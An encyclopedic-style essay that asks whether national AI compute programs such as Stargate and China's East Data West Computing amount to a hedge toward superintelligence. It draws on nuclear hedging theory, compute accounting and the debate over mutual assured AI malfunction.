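# National compute programs as a possible hedge toward superintelligence

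## Compute, superintelligence and the idea of a hedge

A national compute program is an effort by a government, or a private company with government backing, to add computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are Stargate in the United States and East Data West Computing in China. Many other states commit public resources to domestic AI hardware and data centers; the Global Network Initiative's *Investments in AI Infrastructure* gives examples from India, South Korea, Brazil and Canada. Sponsors justify the spending by citing jobs, research, better use of energy and national leadership. A government with enough of this hardware might also be able to build a far more powerful kind of AI soon after deciding to, and until then might tell its rivals that it has no such plan. In nuclear politics, this policy is called hedging.

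### Compute and how to count it

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an international pause in AI development, defines compute as the chips, data centers and electricity that an AI developer runs. The word can also mean the amount of calculation the equipment does.

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model performs well. During inference, chips combine a question with the finished model's weights to produce an answer. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes training as a one-time computation that takes weeks to months on tens of thousands of high-end chips and produces a fixed set of weights, while inference recurs with every query. A single query uses very little compute compared with a training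 run, but the queries add up. OpenAI has around a billion users, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

The same chips can handle both training and inference because both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Companies commonly serve their users on the class of chip they bought for training, such as Nvidia's H100. Training needs very fast links between chips because thousands of them must constantly swap intermediate results, whereas a single machine can answer a query by itself if the model is small enough. Chip designers have begun to specialize, and in April 2026 Google announced one chip for training and another for inference. Even so, Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both "can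 run various workloads" and presents efficiency as the benefit of specializing. A fleet built for chatbots can therefore also train models, but less well than its chip count suggests, especially where the links between chips are slow.

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small part of a developer's research compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that it took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies, over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error margins, so they are weak evidence for an exact share, but counting only the chips for one big run will probably underestimate what a new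 kind of model requires. In Gan's model, serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research all draw on one stock of chips, so a country that used its whole stock to race to superintelligence would have to stop serving its users.

People count compute in several units. An operation is one elementary piece of arithmetic, an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is a total number of operations. The largest run among Epoch AI's key figures, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Operations per second measure speed. An H100 reaches about 10^15 of them at peak when it works with 16-bit numbers, meaning numbers that take up sixteen binary digits each. Chips in a real training run never hold their peak; in its estimates of training costs Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35 percent of it for the main phase. The length of a run then follows from a short formula:

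time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved)

One million H100s running at 30 percent of peak would finish a training run of Grok 4's size in about 19 days, and 100,000 would need a little over six months, if all the chips can work on one job. Lee (2025) reports in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times in a month.

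Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert their capacity to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips at 8-bit precision and uses 16-bit only for chips that lack an 8-bit mode, so its totals can differ somewhat from a strict 16-bit count.

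Megawatts, the last of the units, measure the electricity supply of a site or a fleet. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so power is often the best public clue to their compute. Power converts only roughly into compute. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI translates into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. Two years earlier, the figure was nearly 2 kilowatts. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a gigawatt that a government promises for 2029 will probably support a good deal more compute than a gigawatt today.

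None of these units shows who controls the hardware. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, and most of that capacity lay outside the leading AI labs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. A data center can stand in one country and belong to a company from another, so "national compute" is harder to define than a national stock of uranium.

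### Superintelligence and the balance of power

No one has yet built a superintelligence, and definitions vary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it as systems that substantially surpass humanity in all strategically relevant activities. The second definition arguably sets a higher bar, and it is closer to what would worry a defense ministry. Neither definition identifies an event, like a nuclear test, after which everyone would agree that superintelligence exists.

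Hendrycks and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be more than a new weapon because its owner could speed up all later military invention. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. The only state with superintelligence might learn to find its rivals' missile submarines and mobile launchers, or to shoot down whatever they fired. It would then hold what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly" on power. They write throughout of what AI "could" or "might" do, which is right because nobody knows whether such weapons are feasible. Barnett and Scher also think AI progress could bring a decisive military advantage, but they list turning an AI lead into one among the difficulties a national project would face, along with keeping control of the AI.

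A milder claim does not assume a monopoly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect the countries that host the data centers to shape who controls AI and how people use it. That would be reason enough to want compute, but it favors building in the open and selling the output. The stronger claim would make a hedge worth its cost even if it were false, as long as a government believed that a rival might reach superintelligence alone. The same belief might tempt rivals to sabotage a project before it succeeds, which is the basis of a proposed deterrence regime, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

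### Capacity and policy

Uranium enrichment shows how a peaceful industry can also give a country the option of building a weapon. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Power reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and bomb material about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can make both. Iran has always said its centrifuges were for reactor fuel. In May 2025, a month before American and Israeli air strikes on its nuclear sites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

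Latent capacity is the material ability to build something soon, whatever the holder intends. Iran's centrifuges and stock of partly enriched uranium gave it a great deal of latent capacity. Breakout time is the time from deciding to build the capability to having it. Nuclear officials often use the term more narrowly, for the enrichment step alone. After enrichment, Iran would still have had to shape the uranium into a core and surround it with working explosives, which a State Department official estimated in 2022 would take about a year. Similarly, a country may own enough chips for an enormous training run and still lack the research needed to produce a superintelligence from it.

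Hedging is a deliberate state policy of keeping a fairly quick route to a capability without acquiring it. Levite used the term in *Never Say Never Again* for one of the courses states took when the wave of new nuclear powers that forecasters had feared in the 1960s failed to arrive. Hedging differs from latent capacity only in intention. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of Iran, points out that many countries could build a bomb in time but show no sign of planning to. It treats Iran as a hedger because Iran halted its weapons program under pressure in 2003, then kept improving its enrichment partly to preserve the option.

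Whether a country is hedging depends on its policy decisions, not on how much compute it has. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents. In one, cloud companies bought the chips to serve customers, and the cabinet has never discussed superintelligence. In the other, a security council chose the sites, paid for fast links between them, took legal powers to requisition all of it and told the public that the purpose was better hospitals. Satellite images would show much the same buildings in both countries. Only the second is hedging, and the evidence for that is in budgets, laws, contracts and meeting minutes.

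Breakout times can become short without anyone intending it. Gan models two rival powers that have stopped developing stronger AI while their compute keeps growing for other uses. At the start of the pause, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After two years of both keeping the agreement, it would need less than six months because it has more chips. These figures come from an illustrative scenario in which compute doubles every six months, not from a forecast for any real country. But the mechanism is plausible, so a shrinking breakout time is weak evidence of a plan.

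The nuclear vocabulary also needs care because AI has thousands of uses, while enriched uranium has only a handful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that one of the standard objections is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose. Hatz still defends the comparison because nuclear concepts help people describe strategic situations precisely even where the technologies differ. That seems right for the concept of hedging, but a government's equipment is weaker evidence of its motives in the case of AI, because governments have many ordinary reasons to want chips and few to want a large enrichment plant.

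### The programs and the question

Stargate is a private venture to build data centers for OpenAI. President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025, with first funding from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investor MGX, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. East Data West Computing is a Chinese state plan to shift data processing from the east, which is short of land and energy, to the west. The country's main planning commission and three other central departments approved its network of computing hubs in 2022, according to the State Council's website. Sovereign compute funds, scattered across Europe, Asia and Canada, are mostly public subsidy. For instance, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* funds a public supercomputer and private data centers, according to the OECD's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026).

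A national compute program counts as a hedge toward superintelligence only if it meets five conditions. The government must be within a fairly short time of superintelligence, have chosen that position deliberately, have compute it can direct to that end, hold back from building superintelligence, and deny that it is the goal. Large capacity bears only on the first condition. A government that openly pursued superintelligence as fast as it could would be in a race, and would fail the last two conditions however many chips it had.

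In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the company and its co-signatory SoftBank call the project a strategic capability for national security and look forward to developing AI, and "in particular AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI with human-level abilities. The companies are open about this goal, but AGI falls short of superintelligence, and a company's ambitions are not government policy.

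Judging whether a national compute program is a hedge starts with the nuclear cases, which establish what counts as hedging. The next consideration is how long the country would take to reach superintelligence if it committed all its compute. If it would still be decades away, its motives hardly matter. If the time looks short, evidence of intent is needed to distinguish a hedge from other explanations, including ordinary commerce, insurance against dependence on foreign suppliers, and an open race. Each program must be judged separately because the owners of the chips, the state's powers over them and the stated aims differ between countries.

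## The argument that national compute programs are a hedge

A government that wanted superintelligence would face two dangers. Rivals might attack an open attempt to build it, and if the government made no attempt, it might end up at the mercy of a rival that did. Building a great deal of ordinary AI capacity while putting off the attempt looks like a way to reduce both dangers. In steps, the argument runs:

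1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over every other state.
2. Rivals know this, so an open bid for superintelligence invites them to sabotage it.
3. Falling far behind in AI is also dangerous, because a rival may succeed and leave no time to catch up.
4. General-purpose compute keeps a state near the frontier and gives rivals no clear reason to attack, since the same data centers serve banks, hospitals and armies.
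5. A prudent state therefore builds a large stock of general-purpose compute and stops short of the bid.

No prominent scholar or official appears to have made this argument in full, or to have called the compute programs hedging in the sense that nonproliferation specialists use. Hatz sorts the research that draws on nuclear history into four areas, none of which is hedging: the early governance of new technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The argument is therefore a reconstruction, but several of its premises have defenders, and most of its material comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*.

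### What *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

The deterrence part is MAIM. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds. They could start with espionage and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks against data centers and their power supply, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is because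 the hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centers too large and hot to bury easily, security at most labs is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, the rival instead acts before any attack, to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM therefore does not depend on retaliation or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage.

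The main trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. A large fleet of AI systems would design the next generation, which would design the one after, with hardly any human involvement. AI that only assists human researchers does not count. To keep the standoff from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on a ladder of escalating responses, build data centers away from cities and open them to some form of inspection. They also want states to avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

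The nonproliferation part of the paper is about terrorists and rogue states. Governments would keep track of high-end chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. These measures would put few limits on the great powers' own stocks of compute. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a commentary on the paper, Hendrycks describes efforts to deny compute to powerful states as "worth considering" but not the paper's focus.

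Competitiveness means growing stronger through AI without making a bid for dominance. The recommendations cover drones, legal rules for AI agents and the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and a Chinese invasion could cut off the supply, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States learn to manufacture them at home. Their reasons are economic strength and security of supply. They never describe domestic compute as a reserve for a later bid. They come closest when they compare chip making to the enrichment of uranium for the first atomic bombs at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Enrichment gives a nuclear hedger the option of building a bomb later, so the comparison could suggest a similar role for domestic chip making, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

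In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues argue against such an open bid because it would work only if rivals accepted lasting inferiority, or the risk that an uncontrolled AI kills everyone, without trying to stop the project. They expect rivals to take countermeasures that would leave the United States less secure than before it started.

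### The incentive to wait near the line

The three parts together punish starting an intelligence recursion but encourage much of the preparation for one. A state that starts a recursion risks losing its data centers, but it risks much less if it stops at building chip factories and data centers and training strong commercial models, and it still gets the economic and military benefits. Waiting also improves its position, because a growing stock of compute shortens the time a later dash would take, as in Gan's model of a pause.

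*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, comes close to this reasoning. Delaney suggests that if the United States thinks China would strike and expects to back down itself, its best course might be to "not (visibly) race in the first place". He also describes how the United States could slowly increase its installed compute and the size of its training runs, so that no single step prompts China to intervene. He doubts that a MAIM regime would stay stable without good verification, because each side would fear a secret breakout by the other. He presents this as an analysis of deterrence and does not accuse any existing program of following the plan.

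Hendrycks and colleagues do not answer the objection in this form, but Hendrycks and Khoja's response to other critics contains most of a reply. They draw the line at an activity, so a state does not cross it merely by owning chips. A state that waits below the line will still have exposed data centers when it starts a recursion. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt the project. On that view, a reserve of compute gives a state little advantage, and a state that buried its data centers to protect its dash to superintelligence would reveal its plan. Governments could also leave the exact line vague, as the United States does about cyberattacks on its infrastructure, so that no state knows how close it can safely get. Once inspections were in place, governments could agree on earlier lines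 with wider margins.

The strength of this reply depends on how quickly a recursion would run. Abecassis, another critic whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, argues that it could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. A state already waiting at the line with a large fleet of chips would then have a fair chance of finishing before rivals could stop it, which would have made the wait worthwhile. If the recursion takes a year, the state's data centers are exposed to attack the whole time.

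The reply also shows only that a hedge might fail, and a government that doubted its rivals would act could still choose one. But Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, and Iran had not built a weapon when the air strikes came. A government that stops short of building superintelligence could likewise be attacked if its rivals think it is too close.

### Whether sole possession would be decisive

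Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. By losing nearly all its power, he means that the Communist Party would fall or that China would stop being a great power.

It is less clear whether the belief would be correct. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish the level a state's AI reaches from its lead over others. In their example, a state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Large leads may also be hard to get, because diminishing returns make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up, and a rival can steal a model's weights. AI companies generally stand at two or three on a common five-step scale of security, where five means resisting the highest-priority operations of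 the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI which designs better training methods might still produce a large lead quickly.

Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that AI may help to hide missiles as well as find them, and cites historical evidence that general-purpose technologies take years or decades to spread through an economy. Rendall and colleagues are less reassured. They compare humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans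 might defeat them.

Evidence about what governments currently believe weakens the argument more, because a hedge depends on those beliefs. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, rather than an approaching moment of profound disadvantage. Rendall and colleagues likewise conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is closer to the argument's premise, although he was speaking about AI in general. A government that sees no decisive threshold ahead has little reason to keep a reserve for crossing it, so the premise explains Chinese motives less well than American ones.

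### Whether a bid would bring sabotage

Suppose China did expect to lose nearly everything. Delaney thinks it would then attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by at least six months with a probability of about 60 percent. The milder options on his list are cyberattacks and hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables. The most extreme is a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China much less likely to choose the severe options. He gives another 60 percent to the United States backing down once attacked, and multiplies:

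0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

That figure is his estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI development. The hedging argument needs only a serious danger of sabotage, so it can leave out the last factor, and the first two multiply to 0.42. This is a rough estimate, since the inputs are one analyst's judgments and he treats them as largely independent. Even so, a roughly 40% chance of losing the project would make many governments hesitate to pursue superintelligence openly.

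RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr would put the danger lower. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), they doubt that states could make the threat credible. As Mazarr restates their reasons in a later essay, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would not be reliable enough to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same point about intelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the attacker would have to fear escalation. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the US government left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

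Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms change when the stakes become clear, and that sabotaging a bid for total dominance is self-defense. Rendall and colleagues take a middle position. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear-armed state going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by another, but the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think a strike would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

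This middle position is the most favorable one for the hedging argument. If rivals would never strike, a government has no need to hold back because of them and might as well race. If they would strike at the first large data center, building capacity is no safer than making a bid for superintelligence. Hedging makes sense when rivals tolerate projects that look harmless but attack those that are plainly dangerous, which is roughly what Rendall and colleagues expect.

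Another RAND objection is that giving up AI development would leave a state about as badly off as having a rival destroy it, so a threatened state has no reason to stop. This is a strong objection to MAIM if stopping means closing the whole program. But a hedging state loses much less by stopping, because it keeps its data centers, researchers and paying customers and gives up only its bid for superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it. If so, being able to break out quickly is very valuable, which strengthens the case for preparing in advance.

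### Whether falling behind is dangerous

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the danger with a simple game between two states. If neither races for AGI, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. These payoffs are assumptions chosen to show how the incentives conflict. Each state gets one point more by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, both end up worse off than if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the game to argue against racing, and note that some catastrophes may be worse than a rival's victory.

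They do not give the states a middle option between racing and holding back. A hedge would be such an option, since a state could refrain from racing while keeping the means to start quickly if the other did. This would make the payoff of 0 less likely, provided the state noticed the other racing in time and could catch up. It might also frighten the other state into racing, because the preparations could look like the start of a race.

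A state that is behind could copy the leader by stealing its weights or by training a model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. But stolen weights are of limited use to a state that cannot run them at scale, and it cannot steal data centers over a network. Delaney lists copying as a reason why China might not feel the need to strike, but he adds that China might be unable to compete even with the same models because it has fewer chips. This limit on copying is a better reason to stockpile compute in particular, as opposed to talent or data, than any in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

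The premise that a large gap would be dangerous has the widest support of any in the argument. Even critics of MAIM accept it. Mazarr's alternative strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, includes continued investment so that the United States does not fall decisively behind. He thinks the country is very unlikely to fall that far behind at present but wants the government to guard against it.

### Whether a state can build capacity and stop short

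Two alternatives to MAIM that RAND published in 2026 resemble a hedge in some respects. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while both keep investing and disperse and harden their AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, prepare defenses against AI-enabled weapons and keep as many long-term options open as it can. They say this is not a plan to win the race or to slow it. Both proposals would preserve a route to superintelligence, but neither asks the government to stop before reaching it, so they lack the restraint that defines a hedge. Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller also recommend these policies openly, with no need for denial.

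Mazarr leaves out a stopping point because he expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and no single step would confer absolute dominance. To hedge, a government must know that it has not yet begun a bid for superintelligence. If Mazarr is right, there is no distinct bid to postpone, and a state could keep pace with its rivals year after year and reach superintelligence without ever having decided to build it.

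The intelligence recursion is the best candidate for such a line, but it too may be blurred. Hendrycks and Khoja separate autonomous AI research from research in which AI assists people. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may be under way. The human share of the work could shrink steadily without anyone choosing when to end it. A government could still draw a line by rule, for example by requiring people to approve each new generation of models. Such a rule, if enforced, would be much better evidence of deliberate restraint than the absence of a superintelligence, since no country has built one yet.

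A simpler possible explanation for the capacity is industrial competition. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are both wrong to treat AI as a class of weapons. It sees the contest as one between industrial bases, over compute, chip factories and talent. A government that agreed would want the same data centers and domestic chip supply even if it had no plans to bid for superintelligence. So even if every premise of the hedge argument holds, it shows that hedging would be a reasonable policy for a great power, but not that any government has adopted it.

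## What hedging means in nuclear nonproliferation

Nuclear analysts have spent more than twenty years trying to distinguish states that deliberately maintain the ability to build nuclear weapons from states that merely have it. Their work includes a definition of hedging, some ways to identify it, and mistakes that anyone judging compute programs could easily repeat.

### Levite's definition and the idea of latency

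Discussions of nuclear hedging usually start from Levite's 2002 article *Never Say Never Again*, which defines it as a national strategy of maintaining, "or at least appearing to maintain", a workable way to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly. Under this definition, the option must rest on the country's own technical capacity to produce the weapons within several weeks to a few years. *Living with nuclear hedging* (Bowen and Moran, 2015) quotes the definition and describes Levite's article as the first comprehensive study of the subject.

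Under Levite's definition, a state can hedge by bluffing, since it only has to appear to have the option. The capacity must also be the country's own. Bowen and Moran report a persistent suspicion that Saudi Arabia helped pay for Pakistan's bomb and could ask for weapons in an emergency, but that would be closer to a purchase than to a hedge. A state that needs three years to produce weapons qualifies, as does one that needs three weeks, though rivals would treat the two cases very differently. The definition also does not require a hedger to deny anything.

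Levite placed hedging between the pursuit of nuclear weapons and the rollback of a program. A state can therefore hedge while its capability is growing or shrinking. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* suggests that Iran did the latter when it accepted limits on enrichment in its 2015 deal with the United States and other powers.

Latency is only the material part of hedging. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, framed it as how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to. A country at the low end might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, while one at the high end might have large enrichment plants, experts in the relevant explosives and missiles that could carry a warhead. Sagan looked at several ways of scoring countries on this scale and concluded that any general measure was "likely to be a chimera", as Shaw recalls in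 *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (2022). That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to score compute, which has a shorter history and a less certain end point.

Bowen and Moran describe hedging as "latency with intent". They add that Levite did not explain how an outsider could identify the intent, and most later work has tried to explain this.

### Narang's six strategies

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied how states pursue the bomb, while earlier scholars had mostly studied why they want it. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang, 2017) names four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides hedging into three kinds, making six strategies in all, and arranges them in a decision tree.

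In Narang's decision tree, a state hedges if it faces no acute security threat. A state that does face one still hedges if a great power has formally promised to defend it or, failing that, if its own politicians disagree about wanting the bomb. Otherwise it tries to build the bomb, and its method depends on whether other countries could stop it. The examples below come from Shaw, Switzer's *Seeking The Bomb* (2024, another review of the book), and MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. The exception is Iran, which *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* classes as a hard hedger.

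| Strategy | When Narang expects it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technical hedging | No acute threat | Argentina, Brazil |
| Insurance hedging | Acute threat, but a great power guarantees the state's defense | Japan, West Germany |
| Hard hedging | Acute threat, no guarantee, no agreement at home on building the bomb | Sweden, Switzerland, Iran |
| Sprinting | Agreement at home, and nobody can stop the state | United States, Soviet Union |
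| Sheltered pursuit | Agreement at home, and a major power shields the state from those who could stop it | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Hiding | Agreement at home, but others could stop the state and no major power shields it | South Africa |

Hiding rarely works. Narang counts ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, and only South Africa succeeded.

The three kinds of hedger differ in what they tell the world. Narang, quoted by Shaw, describes a technical hedger's position as "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". An insurance hedger says it would build the bomb under a certain condition, usually the loss of its protector. A hard hedger says openly that it has not ruled out the bomb, and it already has many of the parts. Narang's signs of hard hedging are the ability to make weapons-grade material, theoretical work on weapons, work on delivery vehicles, and a mainstream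 public debate about whether to build the bomb.

This scheme is hard to reconcile with the argument that governments hedge toward superintelligence because they fear sabotage. In Narang's decision tree, vulnerability to attack affects whether a state hides or sprints, not whether it hedges. Neither the United States nor China has a great-power protector, and both are large enough that he would expect them to sprint. If either is hedging, his theory suggests that its leaders see no acute threat or have not agreed that they want superintelligence. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, however, holds that states hedge largely to get some of the security of a bomb without the risks of a full weapons program, and treats political division as an additional cause.

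Switzer calls the tree's logic circular, because a state enters it by seeking the bomb in response to hostile neighbors, and the first question is then whether that state is under threat. He also thinks the deciding factor is whether a state believes its protector will act, whatever the treaty says, and he concludes that the theory is a rule of thumb rather than a testable model. Shaw points out that Narang examined only states that had seriously explored nuclear weapons. That limit matters most here, because the tree can sort suspects by strategy but cannot show whether a state with a lot of equipment should be a suspect at all.

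### How an unbuilt weapon can give leverage

A hedge can be useful before a state builds a bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons might use its potential to build them to deter others. In deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens to build a bomb if provoked. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, declared that whether his country would have to start making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". In deterrence by delayed attack, the state lets a potential attacker know that it would have time to make and use a bomb during a war. In deterrence by doubt, it leaves rivals unsure whether it already has one.

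Such a threat works only if the rival believes that the state will hold back in return for good behavior, and states with advanced programs have trouble making that promise believable. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* summarizes work by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, who finds that latency is best for extracting concessions at a middle level, when a state has become able to produce bomb material. Rivals find it hard to believe the threats of a state with less capability than this, or the assurances of a state with more. Fuhrmann likewise thinks latent deterrence needs a program that is not clearly meant for weapons.

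A hedger who wants leverage must therefore let its rivals know about its capability while leaving them in doubt about its purpose. It denies that it aims to build weapons, and may boast at the same time that it could. In January 2024 an Iranian television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, whether it was time to produce nuclear weapons. He replied that they had never been part of Iran's doctrine, and added that this was "not about the lack of capability".

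Scholars disagree about whether nuclear latency makes a state safer. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with latency were less often targets in disputes, while Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argue that latency raises the risk of preventive pressure. Whether a state is hedging does not depend on who is right, because a government may hedge in the mistaken belief that it will help.

### Japan

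Japan was one of the countries in Levite's original study, along with Egypt and Sweden. It has ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects Japan's nuclear plants. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told parliament that Japan would not possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Fuhrmann writes that no credible analyst believes Japan has any. But in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Japan could make at least a crude nuclear device within a year. Some other analysts put the time at two years, and others at less than six months.

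The evidence that Japan chose to hedge comes mainly from its leaders' statements. According to Shaw's account of Narang's case study, Japan explicitly told the United States that it would acquire nuclear weapons without an unequivocal American guarantee, and Washington acknowledged the message. While defense minister, Satoshi Morimoto called the civilian nuclear program a "latent deterrent." Whenever the region became more dangerous, leaders of all parties publicly alluded to the nuclear option, and each time the United States renewed its promise of protection, a pattern that energy policy alone does not explain.

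Nuclear plants are ambiguous evidence of hedging, because a country that wanted only nuclear electricity and some independence in fuel would build much of what Japan has built. Switzer writes that Japan and West Germany developed their civilian nuclear sectors "partly as a hedge against abandonment", but nobody can say how much of the motive was hedging. Politicians' hints are ambiguous too, since a politician who mentions the bomb may only want the United States to repeat its promise of protection. Narang himself raises the possibility that Japan could not carry out its threat, because its politicians have never shown that they would agree to do so.

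Japan at least has an option in Levite's sense, because his definition requires only the appearance of one. It is less certain that the option deters anyone. Fuhrmann uses Japan to illustrate deterrence by delayed attack and suggests that the risk of later nuclear retaliation "might induce caution" in China or North Korea, but gives no example of an attack that the option prevented.

### Iran

Iran's equipment was stronger evidence of hedging than Japan's because it had so little civilian use. In April 2015 Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges, which could enrich far more uranium than it needed. Russia fueled Iran's one power reactor and was going to fuel the next ones. Bowen and Moran treat such a gap between a program's capabilities and its stated purpose as one of the main signs of a hedge. They also look at secrecy and military involvement. Iran built the sites at Natanz and Arak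 without declaring them, and outsiders exposed both in 2002. In 2011 the IAEA described weapons-relevant research that the defense ministry had coordinated at military-related sites.

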